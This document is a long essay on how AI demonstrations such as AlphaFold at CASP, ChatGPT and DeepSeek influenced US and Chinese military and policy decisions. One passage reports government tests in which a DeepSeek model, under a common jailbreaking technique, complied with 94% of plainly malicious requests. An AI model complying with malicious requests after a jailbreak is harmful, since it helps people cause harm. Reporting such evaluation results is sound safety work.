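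Starting with dogfighting makes sense as a way to win pilots' trust, since they learn it first themselves, but the technical argument for it is weaker. A student pilot who learns to dogfight also picks up judgment and flying skills that carry over to other missions, while Falco learned to keep an opponent inside a cone. Teaching an agent when to fire a missile at a faint radar contact, or when to leave a wingman, requires different training and a different simulator.

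DARPA now has a separate program for combat beyond visual range with several aircraft. Brigadier General James Valpiani, who managed the program in July 2026, led the test pilot school during the X-62A dogfights. He said "many hard questions remain" about how well AI will perform in the confusion of modern war, and how far people can trust it there. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) reports that even in simulation, most research on learning to fight beyond visual range still has only one aircraft on each side.

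## Protein structure prediction and its blind test

Biologists set up the CASP contest in 1994, partly to prevent arguments like the one that went on for months over how much the rules of the AlphaDogfight trials had contributed to the 5–0 score. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won CASP in 2020, and no other landmark demonstration tested an AI system's ability as carefully. CASP measures a system's accuracy across dozens of new problems, whereas a formal proof check, like the one for the Navier–Stokes result, confirms a single answer.

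### How CASP works

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Laboratories can read the amino acid sequence cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment can take years. In the early 1990s, several research groups reported that they could work out shapes from sequences by computer. According to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), some of these groups may have already known the shapes.

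John Moult of the University of Maryland and other scientists designed CASP to rule this out. Each round, held every two years, has four steps:

1. Laboratories that have found a protein's structure but not published it, or are close to finding it, give the organizers its sequence.
2. The organizers send out the sequences, and teams typically have three weeks to return their predictions.
3. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the experimental structures. They see each team's number but not its name.
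4. Everyone meets to discuss the results, and the assessors publish their findings.

The organizers also choose difficult proteins. CASP targets are usually harder to predict than recently solved structures picked at random, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*.

The main score, which runs from 0 to 100, averages the percentages of the chain's amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimeter). Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to what the scores mean:

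| Score | Quality of the prediction |
|---|---|
| About 20 | Mostly random |
| About 50 | Overall shape is right |
| About 70 | Overall shape and local structure are accurate |
| Above 80 | More and more of the details are right |
| Above 95 | As accurate as a model built from experimental data |

Computer predictions did poorly in the early rounds. After the second, the New York Times ran the headline "Proteins 1, Computer 0." In The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*, Moult said that without clear proof that some popular methods were "duds," the field would have kept using them for years. Progress largely stalled from about 2002 to 2016. In 2018, the best scores on hard targets rose from around 40 to over 60, as several leading groups adopted deep learning. The first version of AlphaFold won that round but had the best prediction for only about a third of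 the targets.

This record also makes CASP useful for checking claims about the pace of progress. CASP has used the same score since the late 1990s, so its results show both the long stall and the jump that followed. A single Go match shows that a program has passed the human champion, but not how fast it got there.

### The result in 2020

AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. Even for the hardest targets, it usually scored above 80, while the next-best predictions scored below 60. CASP also ranks teams by adding up how many standard deviations their predictions were above the average. By this measure, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 and the runner-up 92.1, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* identifies the runner-up as biochemist David Baker's group.

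AlphaFold 2's predictions were so good that the assessors wondered about fraud. At an online meeting in August 2020, when they knew AlphaFold 2 only as group 427, one of them said that either the group was close to solving the problem "or they cheated somehow." Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, proposed a test using a protein from a microbe's cell membrane. They had X-ray data for the protein but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure, so nobody could have leaked the answer. They solved the structure easily when they started from AlphaFold 2's prediction. Other teams' predictions had the right overall shape but too many local errors to help.

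DeepMind did not choose the problems, mark the answers or decide which results to announce, which removes most of the doubts that surrounded the dogfights. CASP is still selective, because it mostly tests proteins whose structures laboratories can measure. Proteins without a stable shape are hard to measure, so a high score is little evidence of how well a system predicts them.

### Was protein folding "solved"?

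Moult closed the 2020 conference by saying that the problem was solved for single protein chains. Lupas and colleagues agreed, provided that the program had access to databases of known sequences and structures and that the protein was one that folds. They dismissed as semantics the complaint that a solution requires understanding, but still called AlphaFold 2 the start of a new path rather than the last step toward solving the problem.

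Papers on CASP's 2024 round use weaker wording. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* uses the phrase "largely solved," and *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* uses "at least partly solved." Much of the difference comes from what people include in the problem.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's final shape, but not its folding pathway, the steps by which the chain reaches that shape. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* argues that people often say "protein folding" when they mean only predicting the final shape. The pathway matters for medicine because diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's can begin when proteins fold incorrectly. This objection has held up well. *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics* describes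 Pathfinder, a newer method built to predict pathways. Its developers tested it on 30 proteins. It did well enough on 11 and badly on 6, and there was too little experimental data to judge the other 13. A blind contest for pathways would face the same shortage of data.

Proteins usually work by attaching to other molecules. AlphaFold 3, released in May 2024, can predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as with each other. But *AlphaFold3 at CASP16* (Elofsson, 2025) found AlphaFold 3 only slightly better than methods based on AlphaFold 2 at predicting protein complexes. The advantage disappeared when researchers had AlphaFold 2 generate a very large number of candidate structures. The assessment of that category, by Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), is titled *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16: Are We Making Progress?*

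China's state news agency Xinhua reported that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories of the 2026 round, including protein complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and selects the best result. The rankings show that the system beat the other entries in those categories, but not how close its predictions came to the experimental structures.

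Some proteins are flexible and take a definite shape only when they interact with another molecule. A scientist at Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company, told Fortune (2024) that AlphaFold 3 was still inaccurate on these proteins. Only two of the 101 targets in CASP's 2024 round were sets of alternative shapes. CASP made such sets a major area of expansion for 2026, which suggests that the organizers consider this part of the problem unsolved.

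To design a drug, chemists need to know where a molecule will attach to a protein and how tightly, and CASP now tests predictions of both. Even perfect predictions would not show whether the drug is safe or helps patients. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concluded that AI design tools help researchers choose what to test more quickly but don't replace the experiments. The Tianjin center's chief scientist, who helped lead the team, told Xinhua that its models had already brought real progress in screening antibody drugs, but he gave no figures.

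The evidence for AlphaFold's value is much stronger in basic biology. Scientists have used it and similar tools to predict hundreds of millions of structures. In May 2026, another AI tool, ESMFold2, produced an atlas that greatly enlarged the known range of proteins (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts*). Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker, whose group was runner-up in 2020. The prize recognized structure prediction and protein design, so it doesn't settle the arguments over pathways or flexible proteins.

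DeepMind has since broken up the AlphaFold team. According to Randolph's *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, the system had largely accomplished the task it was built for, and outside researchers were already continuing the work. Moult's statement therefore holds up well if "solved" means predicting the shape of most single proteins that have a stable shape.

General-purpose AI is starting to do the same task. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (2026) tested whether coding agents could predict protein structures from sequences. The agents did reasonably well with access to protein databases but much worse without them, and were barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts.

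### What security institutions made of it

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published a draft of its final report in January 2021, soon after the CASP result. The Go match appeared in the draft's second paragraph. AlphaFold got one sentence in the last of 16 chapters, where the commission credited an unnamed "AI network" with "substantial progress" toward predicting protein shapes. This was more cautious than Moult's verdict.

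The commission treated AlphaFold 2's result as news about biology and used it to support a national strategy for biological manufacturing. Elsewhere in the draft, it wrote that breakthroughs in more general AI were "decades away." That forecast looks far too slow now that general-purpose models prove famous theorems, but AlphaFold 2 could do only one task and gave the commission little reason to expect such models so soon.

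NSCAI's *Defending America in the AI Era* summarizes the final report's chapter on threats, which warned that AI might help someone engineer a deadlier pathogen and that China was collecting genetic data from around the world. The summary does not mention AlphaFold. The commission had nearly finished its work by November 2020, which may explain why it gave the result so little attention.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a separate commission that Congress created, published its report in April 2025, so timing can't explain why its *Executive Summary* mentions AlphaFold only once. The summary describes AlphaFold as a tool that helps scientists do in a weekend what used to take months or years. It then predicts "a ChatGPT moment for biotechnology", which means that even specialists in biotechnology used a chatbot, not AlphaFold, as their model of a landmark. The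 summary warns that the United States will never catch up if China reaches that moment first.

The commission asked for at least $15 billion over five years. It justified the request mainly by citing Chinese investment, Chinese control of drug manufacturing and the threat of an enemy using biology as a weapon, none of which depends on how accurately AlphaFold predicts protein structures.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, drew a more direct lesson from how AlphaFold was made. AlphaFold could learn to predict protein structures because scientists had spent decades building a public, standardized database of them. The Academies therefore advised the Defense Department to watch for new biological datasets, since good data on a problem may be the first sign that AI will soon be able to work on it. Officials can use this lesson before the next demonstration because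 they know what to look for. The biotechnology commission also treats data as a strategic asset in *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*.

The Chinese military is clearly interested in biology. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (2025) defines the Chinese term *zhishengquan*, or "biological dominance," as the recognition of biology as a domain of warfare. But the commission also says that China has made biotechnology a priority for 20 years, so the interest began long before AlphaFold. No publicly known PLA response to AlphaFold compares with the PLA's workshop on Go and command. Xinhua's report on the 2026 contest calls CASP the "Olympics" of its field and presents the win as a success for Chinese supercomputing and science. It doesn't mention defense.

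Several things could explain why AlphaFold attracted less military attention than Go:

- It had no opponent. PLA writers compared a Go player to a commander, but nobody is trying to defeat the person who predicts a protein's shape.
- There was nothing to watch. CASP teams submitted files and waited for a conference.
- The audience was specialized. An officer can understand a 4–1 score without help, but not a median of 92.4.
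- It came later. By November 2020 China had a national AI plan and the Pentagon had run its dogfights, so planners already expected AI to matter.

The lack of an opponent is probably the most important of these explanations for military writers. The lack of a specialist audience can't be the whole explanation, because the biotechnology commission understood the subject and still gave AlphaFold only one sentence in its summary. The comparison may also be unfair to the PLA, because its doctors and biologists could have discussed AlphaFold in medical journals that analysts of military strategy rarely read.

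### A demonstration made for a security audience

In 2022, Fabio Urbina and three colleagues published a short paper on how someone could misuse AI designed for drug discovery. Urbina worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company. A Swiss government laboratory for protection against chemical and biological weapons had invited the company to speak about misuse at a conference, and the team prepared with a computer exercise, without making any of the substances involved. They wanted to warn other drug researchers, and admitted that they had been naive about the danger. They recommended more ethics training and tighter control over access to such tools.

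This was a much weaker test than CASP. The team chose the problem, ran the system and reported the result, with no independent assessor and no laboratory confirmation. Yet the paper quickly became a standard example in policy writing about AI and weapons, because it addressed a question that security officials already had. CASP measured how well AI could help biologists, so officials had to work out the military implications themselves.

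Researchers need a fair sample of problems to show that a tool is reliable, but one convincing example can be enough to show that misuse is possible. A result on a computer is only part of such an example, since someone would still have to make the substance. The National Academies drew the same distinction for biology in 2025, finding that AI could help design toxins, but that the likely harm would be local and that physically producing a biological weapon remained a major obstacle.

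Official concern has grown since then. CNAS (2024), the think tank where Elsa Kania had studied the PLA, examined whether fears of AI-enabled biological weapons were justified, including Vice President Kamala Harris's warning that they "could endanger the very existence of humanity." The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) added AI to its list of technology priorities. The update relied on controlled trials of whether AI models could help people misuse biology and on research on protein design tools. Controlled trials are better evidence than a single exercise, and they test the danger directly, which CASP was not designed to do.

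### Did the blind test reduce disagreement?

Observers broadly agreed on how well AlphaFold performed the task. Rival scientists, two American commissions and the Chinese state press each accept either CASP as a fair measure or AlphaFold as a real advance. No prominent critic dismissed the result as theater, as Missy Cummings did with the dogfights, and the contest itself settled the one serious suspicion of cheating. The scientists who still objected to the word "solved" mostly agreed about what AlphaFold 2 could do.

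Some of this agreement may have been easy to reach because few people in defense had any reason to dispute a protein's shape. Fighter pilots, by contrast, had their jobs and pride at stake in the dogfights. A blind test of something that threatened military careers might meet more resistance.

The CASP test did much less to settle strategic claims, because a different score would hardly have changed what the two commissions and the National Academies concluded from AlphaFold. Their conclusions differed but were compatible. One commission took AlphaFold as support for more biological manufacturing, the other took it as a sign of a race with China, and the National Academies took it as a reason to monitor data.

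Defense ministries could use similar blind tests for some of their problems. An organizer could hold back recordings from sonar exercises in which the submarine's position is known, or maintenance records showing which engines later failed, and have independent assessors score the predictions. Campaign planning is harder to test this way because nobody can measure how a war would have gone under a plan the commander rejected.

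## Official decisions after ChatGPT and DeepSeek

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and officers and officials could try it on their own work the same day, but the Pentagon took three years to offer a chatbot to its whole workforce. Its decisions during that time are better evidence of its beliefs than its speeches, because a ban slows people's work and a contract uses money that could go to other programs.

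### The Pentagon's first reactions

Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, had taught machine learning at the Naval Postgraduate School and led machine learning teams at Dropbox and Lyft. He testified to Congress for the first time in March 2023, just over three months after ChatGPT came out. His opening statement stressed data quality and didn't mention chatbots (House Armed Services Committee, *Defense in a Digital Era*, 2024, hearing transcript).

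In May 2023, the Pentagon's chief AI officer was asked about generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) at a conference in Baltimore. He said he was "scared to death," according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon chief AI officer ‘scared to death’ of potential for AI* (2023). He called ChatGPT a "perfect tool for disinformation" because it sounded authoritative even when it was wrong. He also worried that Americans would trust it too much, and said the Pentagon had no tools for detecting false output.

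Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, who ran the agency responsible for the Pentagon's networks, had opened the same conference with a clone of his own voice, revealing only afterwards that AI had produced it. The trick illustrated what frightened Martell, but Skinner said he was "not scared" and that whoever learned to use the technology and guard against it would have the high ground.

On August 10, 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks created Task Force Lima to work out where the department could use generative AI. In a memo that Inside Defense quoted, she wrote that the technologies offered new opportunities "just as they pose significant new risks." Martell led the group. In Defense One's *The Pentagon just launched a generative AI task force* (2023), he judged uses by whether someone could easily check the output. Drafting a document was fine, because its author would correct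 it before sending it to superiors. He ruled out "anything kinetic," meaning anything that involved using weapons.

The Space Force acted more quickly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Pumps the Brakes on ChatGPT-Like Technology With Temporary Ban* reported that a September 29 memo from the service's technology chief, Lisa Costa, temporarily barred members from putting government data into chatbots without approval. Bloomberg Law's *Space Force Pauses Generative AI Based on Security Concerns* (2023) reported that the memo cited data security as one reason. The ban is therefore weak evidence of what the Space Force thought of ChatGPT's abilities, though it suggests that some people found chatbots useful.

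That month Martell also told Congress in a written statement that AI was a collection of separate applications, each with its own algorithms, data and measures of success (Martell 2023, in *How Federal Agencies Are Harnessing Artificial Intelligence*). This view was already becoming outdated, since the same chatbot could summarize a contract and write computer code. But he was right that each use needs its own measure of success, because a model that summarizes contracts well may still be bad at logistics.

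### An argument over novices and experts

In March 2024, shortly before leaving the government, Martell told Congress there was a gap "between the science and the marketing." His office planned to rate language models on a scale like the one for self-driving cars, where level five means no human ever needs to take over. He said companies had claimed level five, but the models were at level three, with a few doing some level-four work.

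Martell thought AI could help experts, but that it was dangerous to let novices using AI replace them because the output was so hard to check. Representative Matt Gaetz disagreed, saying he had seen many novices perform like experts with these tools (Breaking Defense, *‘Useful’ or ‘dangerous’*, 2024).

Both of them could have formed their views by watching people use the same chatbot. Anyone can see that a novice has produced an impressive document, but it often takes an expert to find the mistakes in it. When ChatGPT opened to the public, many more people therefore saw its strengths than noticed its errors.

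By then Task Force Lima had assessed more than 200 proposed uses. Martell's technology chief, Bill Streilein, said the most promising were in the back office, filling in forms and summarizing documents. Intelligence analysis was also promising, since analysts are used to unreliable information and routinely double-check it. The Washington Times (2024) reported Martell's parting warning against vendors that presented AI as the solution to existential problems, or the cause of them.

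### From pilot projects to 3 million desktops

The *Task Force Lima Executive Summary*, published in December 2024 by Martell's former office, CDAO, recommended closing the task force and continuing its work elsewhere. It found many promising uses, but also hallucinations (plausible falsehoods), security weaknesses, poor testing methods and too little computing power. The Pentagon's procedures for buying hardware were too slow for software that changed every few months. The summary doesn't mention the rating scale that Streilein had promised for the end of June.

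The task force wanted more pilot projects before any department-wide rollout. It also wanted the Pentagon to expand its own experimental chatbots, NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, so that employees wouldn't paste sensitive information into public ones. The same security worries had earlier led to the Space Force's ban.

A new group, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, took over much of the work. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Google and similar deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google’s Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers*. On December 9, 2025, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that gave staff a government version of Google's Gemini. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, promised that 3 million employees, troops and contractors would have AI on their desktops by the end of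 the week.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told everyone in the department to start using GenAI.mil immediately. "AI should be in your battle rhythm every single day," he wrote in an email quoted in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez). His memo suggested tasks such as writing documents and doing research, according to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025). The platform could handle sensitive information, but nothing classified.

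The launch announcement from the War Department (2025), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, gave two main reasons: a presidential mandate and a global race with "no prize for second place." It also said that connecting Gemini to Google Search would "ensure outputs are reliable." Links to web pages make answers easier to check if someone reads the pages, but this was a much stronger promise than Martell would have made, and the announcement gave no error rates to support it.

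Language models had improved a great deal since 2023, and companies now sold versions that met the Pentagon's security rules. But the department also had new leaders, who worried much more about falling behind than about mistakes. The announcement cited no tests, so the launch is better evidence that the Pentagon had become more willing to accept errors than that it had found the models reliable.

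In August 2026 the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok, xAI's chatbot, again only for unclassified work. Vincent (2026) explains in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Claude, Anthropic's model, was supposed to join them but didn't. Anthropic wanted contract terms forbidding its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use it for any lawful purpose, declared the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products. A federal judge ruled in August that these actions were "illegal and baseless." The choice of models on GenAI.mil therefore reflects a dispute over contract terms as well as the models' quality.

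### How much people use GenAI.mil

| Date | Usage figure |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 80,000 people using AI in the department |
| February 2026 | More than 1 million people had used GenAI.mil |
| April 2026 | More than 1.2 million |
| June 2026 | More than 1.6 million |
| August 2026 | 1.7 million |
| September 2026 | More than 2 million in a single week |

Michael gave the December figure in June, in remarks that DefenseScoop (2026) covered. The War Department's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* gives the February figure. DefenseScoop (2026) gives the April figure and also reported mixed early reactions from users. The August figure comes from Fortune (2026), and the latest comes from Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

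The last two rows are hard to reconcile. The August figure seems to include everyone who had ever used the site, yet less than a month later an even larger number used it in a single week. The arrival of ChatGPT and Grok may have brought in hundreds of thousands of new users, or the Pentagon may have changed how it counts them.

The number of users is also a poor measure of how much they use it. In June the Department of War reported 1.6 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" in the first six months. If that means between 20 and 90 million, the average user typed 12 to 56 prompts, or roughly one every two weeks to two a week. Many people joined partway through, so regular users did more, but the average was still far below the daily use that Hegseth had ordered.

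In 2023 Martell told Congress that he wanted to measure his office by outcomes instead of effort, and that a tool that went unused after delivery wasn't a success. GenAI.mil is clearly being used, but it is much less clear what the department has gained from it. The June announcement said that staff had cut many tasks "from months to days" but didn't specify which tasks or who had measured the time saved.

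Officials who work with AI describe mixed results. Paul Damchik, an adviser to the Army's intelligence chief, said in November 2026 that AI had "really earned its place" in recognizing targets, which used to take analysts far longer (Mitchell, 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). But he said vendors kept overpromising on automated intelligence analysis, which "doesn't exist today." Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, found AI most useful for taking over routine work. Both views fit Martell's 2024 advice to use AI to help experts instead of replacing them.

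### What researchers made of ChatGPT

Researchers disagreed about ChatGPT from the start, partly because they were judging different things. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told reporters in January 2023 that ChatGPT was well put together but "not particularly innovative" in its underlying techniques. He was right, since OpenAI had described its method of training on human ratings in early 2022.

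In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, on tasks it was unlikely to have seen before, such as drawing a unicorn by writing code and working out how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. They concluded that it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of general intelligence, but noted that it was bad at planning and made mistakes in arithmetic. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and the group tested an early version that outsiders couldn't use, so readers had to take much of this on trust.

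Others changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in May 2023 and told the New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. He then gave a range of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. Even researchers who wanted to draw attention to the technology's harms were impressed. *Amplifying Limitations, Harms and Risks of Large Language Models* (2023) warned against accepting it blindly, but conceded that the coherence of ChatGPT's writing "has surprised many researchers."

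Later models supported the people who saw early signs of general ability. By September 2026, agents built on a general-purpose model had produced the Navier–Stokes proof, which nobody could dismiss as fluent imitation. It is too early to judge Hinton's range of 2028 to 2043, but his change of mind looks justified.

LeCun's record is mixed. On a podcast in January 2022, he argued that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would learn that an object resting on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots soon answered such questions correctly. His broader argument, that predicting text alone will not lead to human-level intelligence, is harder to judge because leading models are now also trained with reinforcement learning.

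Martell's skepticism in 2023 was therefore well within the range of expert opinion. He worried about whether a soldier could rely on the output, and a model that can prove a theorem can still invent a citation in a staff memo. He was also right to call it an open question whether hallucinations would ever go away, instead of predicting that they wouldn't.

### What DeepSeek's cost figure covered

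DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, and a week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day. After reports that the Chinese company had trained a leading model for less than $6 million, many investors concluded that AI would need far fewer chips than they had thought. On the day of the drop, President Donald Trump called the release "a wake-up call for our industries" but added that a cheaper method could also be good for America.

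The famous cost figure came from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published a month before R1. It covers the model that R1 was built on, not R1 itself. DeepSeek multiplied the hours its Nvidia H800 chips had run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

| Stage of training DeepSeek-V3 | Chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
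| Learning to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Further training to make it useful | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The report said this figure covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments. It also left out salaries and the cost of buying the chips. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $61 million at $30,000 each, not counting servers, networks or a building. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. In September 2025, DeepSeek put the added cost of turning V3 into R1 at only $294,000.

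Outsiders could at least check whether DeepSeek's reported chip hours were plausible. Training takes roughly 6 calculations per active parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. Spread over 2.664 million chip hours, that is about 340 trillion calculations a second per chip, roughly a third of the H800's maximum speed at standard precision. Well-run training often reaches about that speed, so the reported figure is plausible without any secret chips.

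Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepted the figure but disputed what people concluded from it. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), he argued in three steps:

1. The cost of training a model of a given quality had been falling about fourfold a year.
2. V3 was somewhat worse than the best American models of the previous year, by an amount worth about another factor of two in cost.
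3. A model like V3 should therefore cost about eight times less than those American models, without any special breakthrough.

Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best-known model of 2024, had cost "a few $10M's" to train. Eight times DeepSeek's figure is about $45 million, which is consistent with his statement. A slower fall in costs would be consistent with it too. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year. On that basis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost about $32 million, which is still a few tens of millions.

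Amodei had an interest in this argument, since he ran a competitor of DeepSeek and his essay called for tighter limits on selling chips to China. Only Anthropic knew exactly what Sonnet had cost. But his argument doesn't depend much on that number, because the main mistake in the public debate was comparing the cost of one Chinese training run with American companies' total spending on data centers.

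Amodei agreed with the politicians on one important point. He wrote that the savings were expected, but that it was new for a Chinese company to be the first to demonstrate them. "Wake-up call" was fair for anyone who had assumed that Chinese labs were years behind. The panic was wrong insofar as it assumed that cheap training would make American chips and data centers unnecessary. Nvidia recovered its losses and in July 2025 became the first company worth $4 trillion.

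DeepSeek had also published R1's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with enough computing power could run it and test its abilities. Within days, researchers at Berkeley reported reproducing R1's training method at small scale, on a number game, for about $30. But outsiders couldn't tell from the weights how many failed experiments came before the final run. The weights were the most open part of the demonstration, yet they got much less attention than DeepSeek's stated cost, which nobody outside the company could fully audit.

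### How governments responded to DeepSeek

On January 24, 2025, three days before Trump's remarks and Nvidia's fall, the US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity," citing security and ethical concerns. Some Pentagon employees tried the chatbot from work computers, according to Bloomberg, and the department began blocking it later that month. Taiwan, Australia and several American states soon banned it from government devices, and Italy's privacy regulator blocked the app.

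Governments banned DeepSeek's chatbot mostly because of concerns about data going to servers in China. The bans caused little disruption, since few government employees had come to depend on a chatbot released a week earlier, and they provide almost no evidence about whether officials thought R1 had changed the balance of power.

Chip export policy is a better test of that belief because restrictions cost American companies money. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. It reversed that decision in July, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Trump's talk of a wake-up call did not lead to a lasting policy of keeping chips from Chinese companies. Supporters of the sales argued that it was better to keep China dependent on American technology.

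The open weights did allow a more careful official response. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own tests of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, a newer version of R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The department had a political interest in promoting American AI, but other researchers could repeat the tests because the weights were public.

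### DeepSeek in the PLA

The Chinese military was looking for language models before DeepSeek released R1. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a CSET study, examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. One request was for "large foundation models" to work together on video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources. PLA newspapers had also been discussing ChatGPT. The PLA was therefore already interested in this technology when DeepSeek provided a strong Chinese model that any unit or contractor could download for free and run on its own computers.

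Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suited quick experiments with whatever model was newest. Adoption was fast. In March 2025, a PLA hospital said it was using R1 to suggest treatment plans. In June, an unnamed State Department official told Reuters that PLA procurement records referred to DeepSeek more than 150 times, but did not publish the records. In October, Reuters reported that a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 mentioned DeepSeek, while only one mentioned Qwen, a rival model from the Chinese company Alibaba. By then, the state-owned arms maker Norinco had also presented a military vehicle that it said used DeepSeek.

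This is good evidence that the PLA wanted to use DeepSeek and some evidence that it did so in hospitals. It is weak evidence of use in combat units, because a tender shows only what a buyer hopes to get, and a manufacturer has an incentive to mention a famous model. Probasco and colleagues note that their collection contains no classified documents, where the most sensitive projects would appear.

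They also found signs that the PLA was seeking advanced American-designed chips and using Chinese language models trained on them, and warned that looser export rules would help the PLA. DeepSeek's V3 is an example of their concern because it was trained on Nvidia chips, though many people took it as proof that China no longer needed American hardware.

Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that a system using DeepSeek had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for a team of human planners. Reuters could not verify the claim. Even if the timing is right, a commander would also need to know how often the system's assessments were correct.

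## What large collections of Chinese military writing show

Foreign readers usually encounter claims like the one from Xi'an one at a time, and the most dramatic ones spread most widely. In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (2021), Bassler and Noon quoted a Chinese author who predicted that Star Wars would "become a reality," though they cautioned that such writings were "not authoritative." *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* (2026), from India's Takshashila Institution, describes inflated expectations in the PLA, whose writers often treat AI as a quick way to make up for the force's lack of combat experience.

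Accounts like these suggest that the Chinese military was overly impressed by the demonstrations. Several researchers have read or counted large numbers of Chinese texts to find out how typical such views are.

### A year of theory articles in PLA Daily

Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, reviewed every article on military theory that PLA Daily, the Chinese military's official newspaper, published in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), he reports that 132 of about 370 articles, or 36%, discussed military uses of AI. Forty covered decision-making, 27 covered unmanned weapons, 14 covered operations to influence what people think and feel, and 10 covered keeping track of the battlefield.

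Some writers concluded directly from a demonstration that AI would take over command in three phases. Commanders would first ask a language model about similar wars in the past, then have it write whole operational plans, and finally let AI dominate decisions from planning through combat. To support the last phase, they argued that AI had a good chance of surpassing most commanders because it had beaten 90% of candidates on the American bar exam and 99% in a biology olympiad. But exams have known answers, and candidates don't face an enemy trying to deceive them, as commanders do.

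Another argument was that a future AI might predict wars without studying human experience of war, because AlphaZero had used no human knowledge and still beat AlphaGo, which had learned from human games. But both programs practiced in an exact simulation of their game, and nobody has an exact simulation of war.

Other writers in the same newspaper pointed out that ChatGPT only predicted likely next words, could not understand its errors or update itself in real time, and would give more or less random answers on military subjects missing from its training data. Battlefield data is also hard to learn from because it is unlabeled and the enemy fills it with decoys.

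Takagi concluded that PLA writers knew the risks, including the risk of overestimating AI, and were betting on AI anyway. Some argued that a large enough model might suddenly gain abilities that smaller ones lacked, and cited ChatGPT as proof. Their view of AI's general ability now looks more accurate than that of the writers who expected AI to approach human intelligence but not surpass it, because models can prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Nobody has yet tested whether a model could plan better than most commanders. Takagi doesn't count how many writers held each view, so readers can't tell which was more common in the 132 articles.

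### Who makes the final decision

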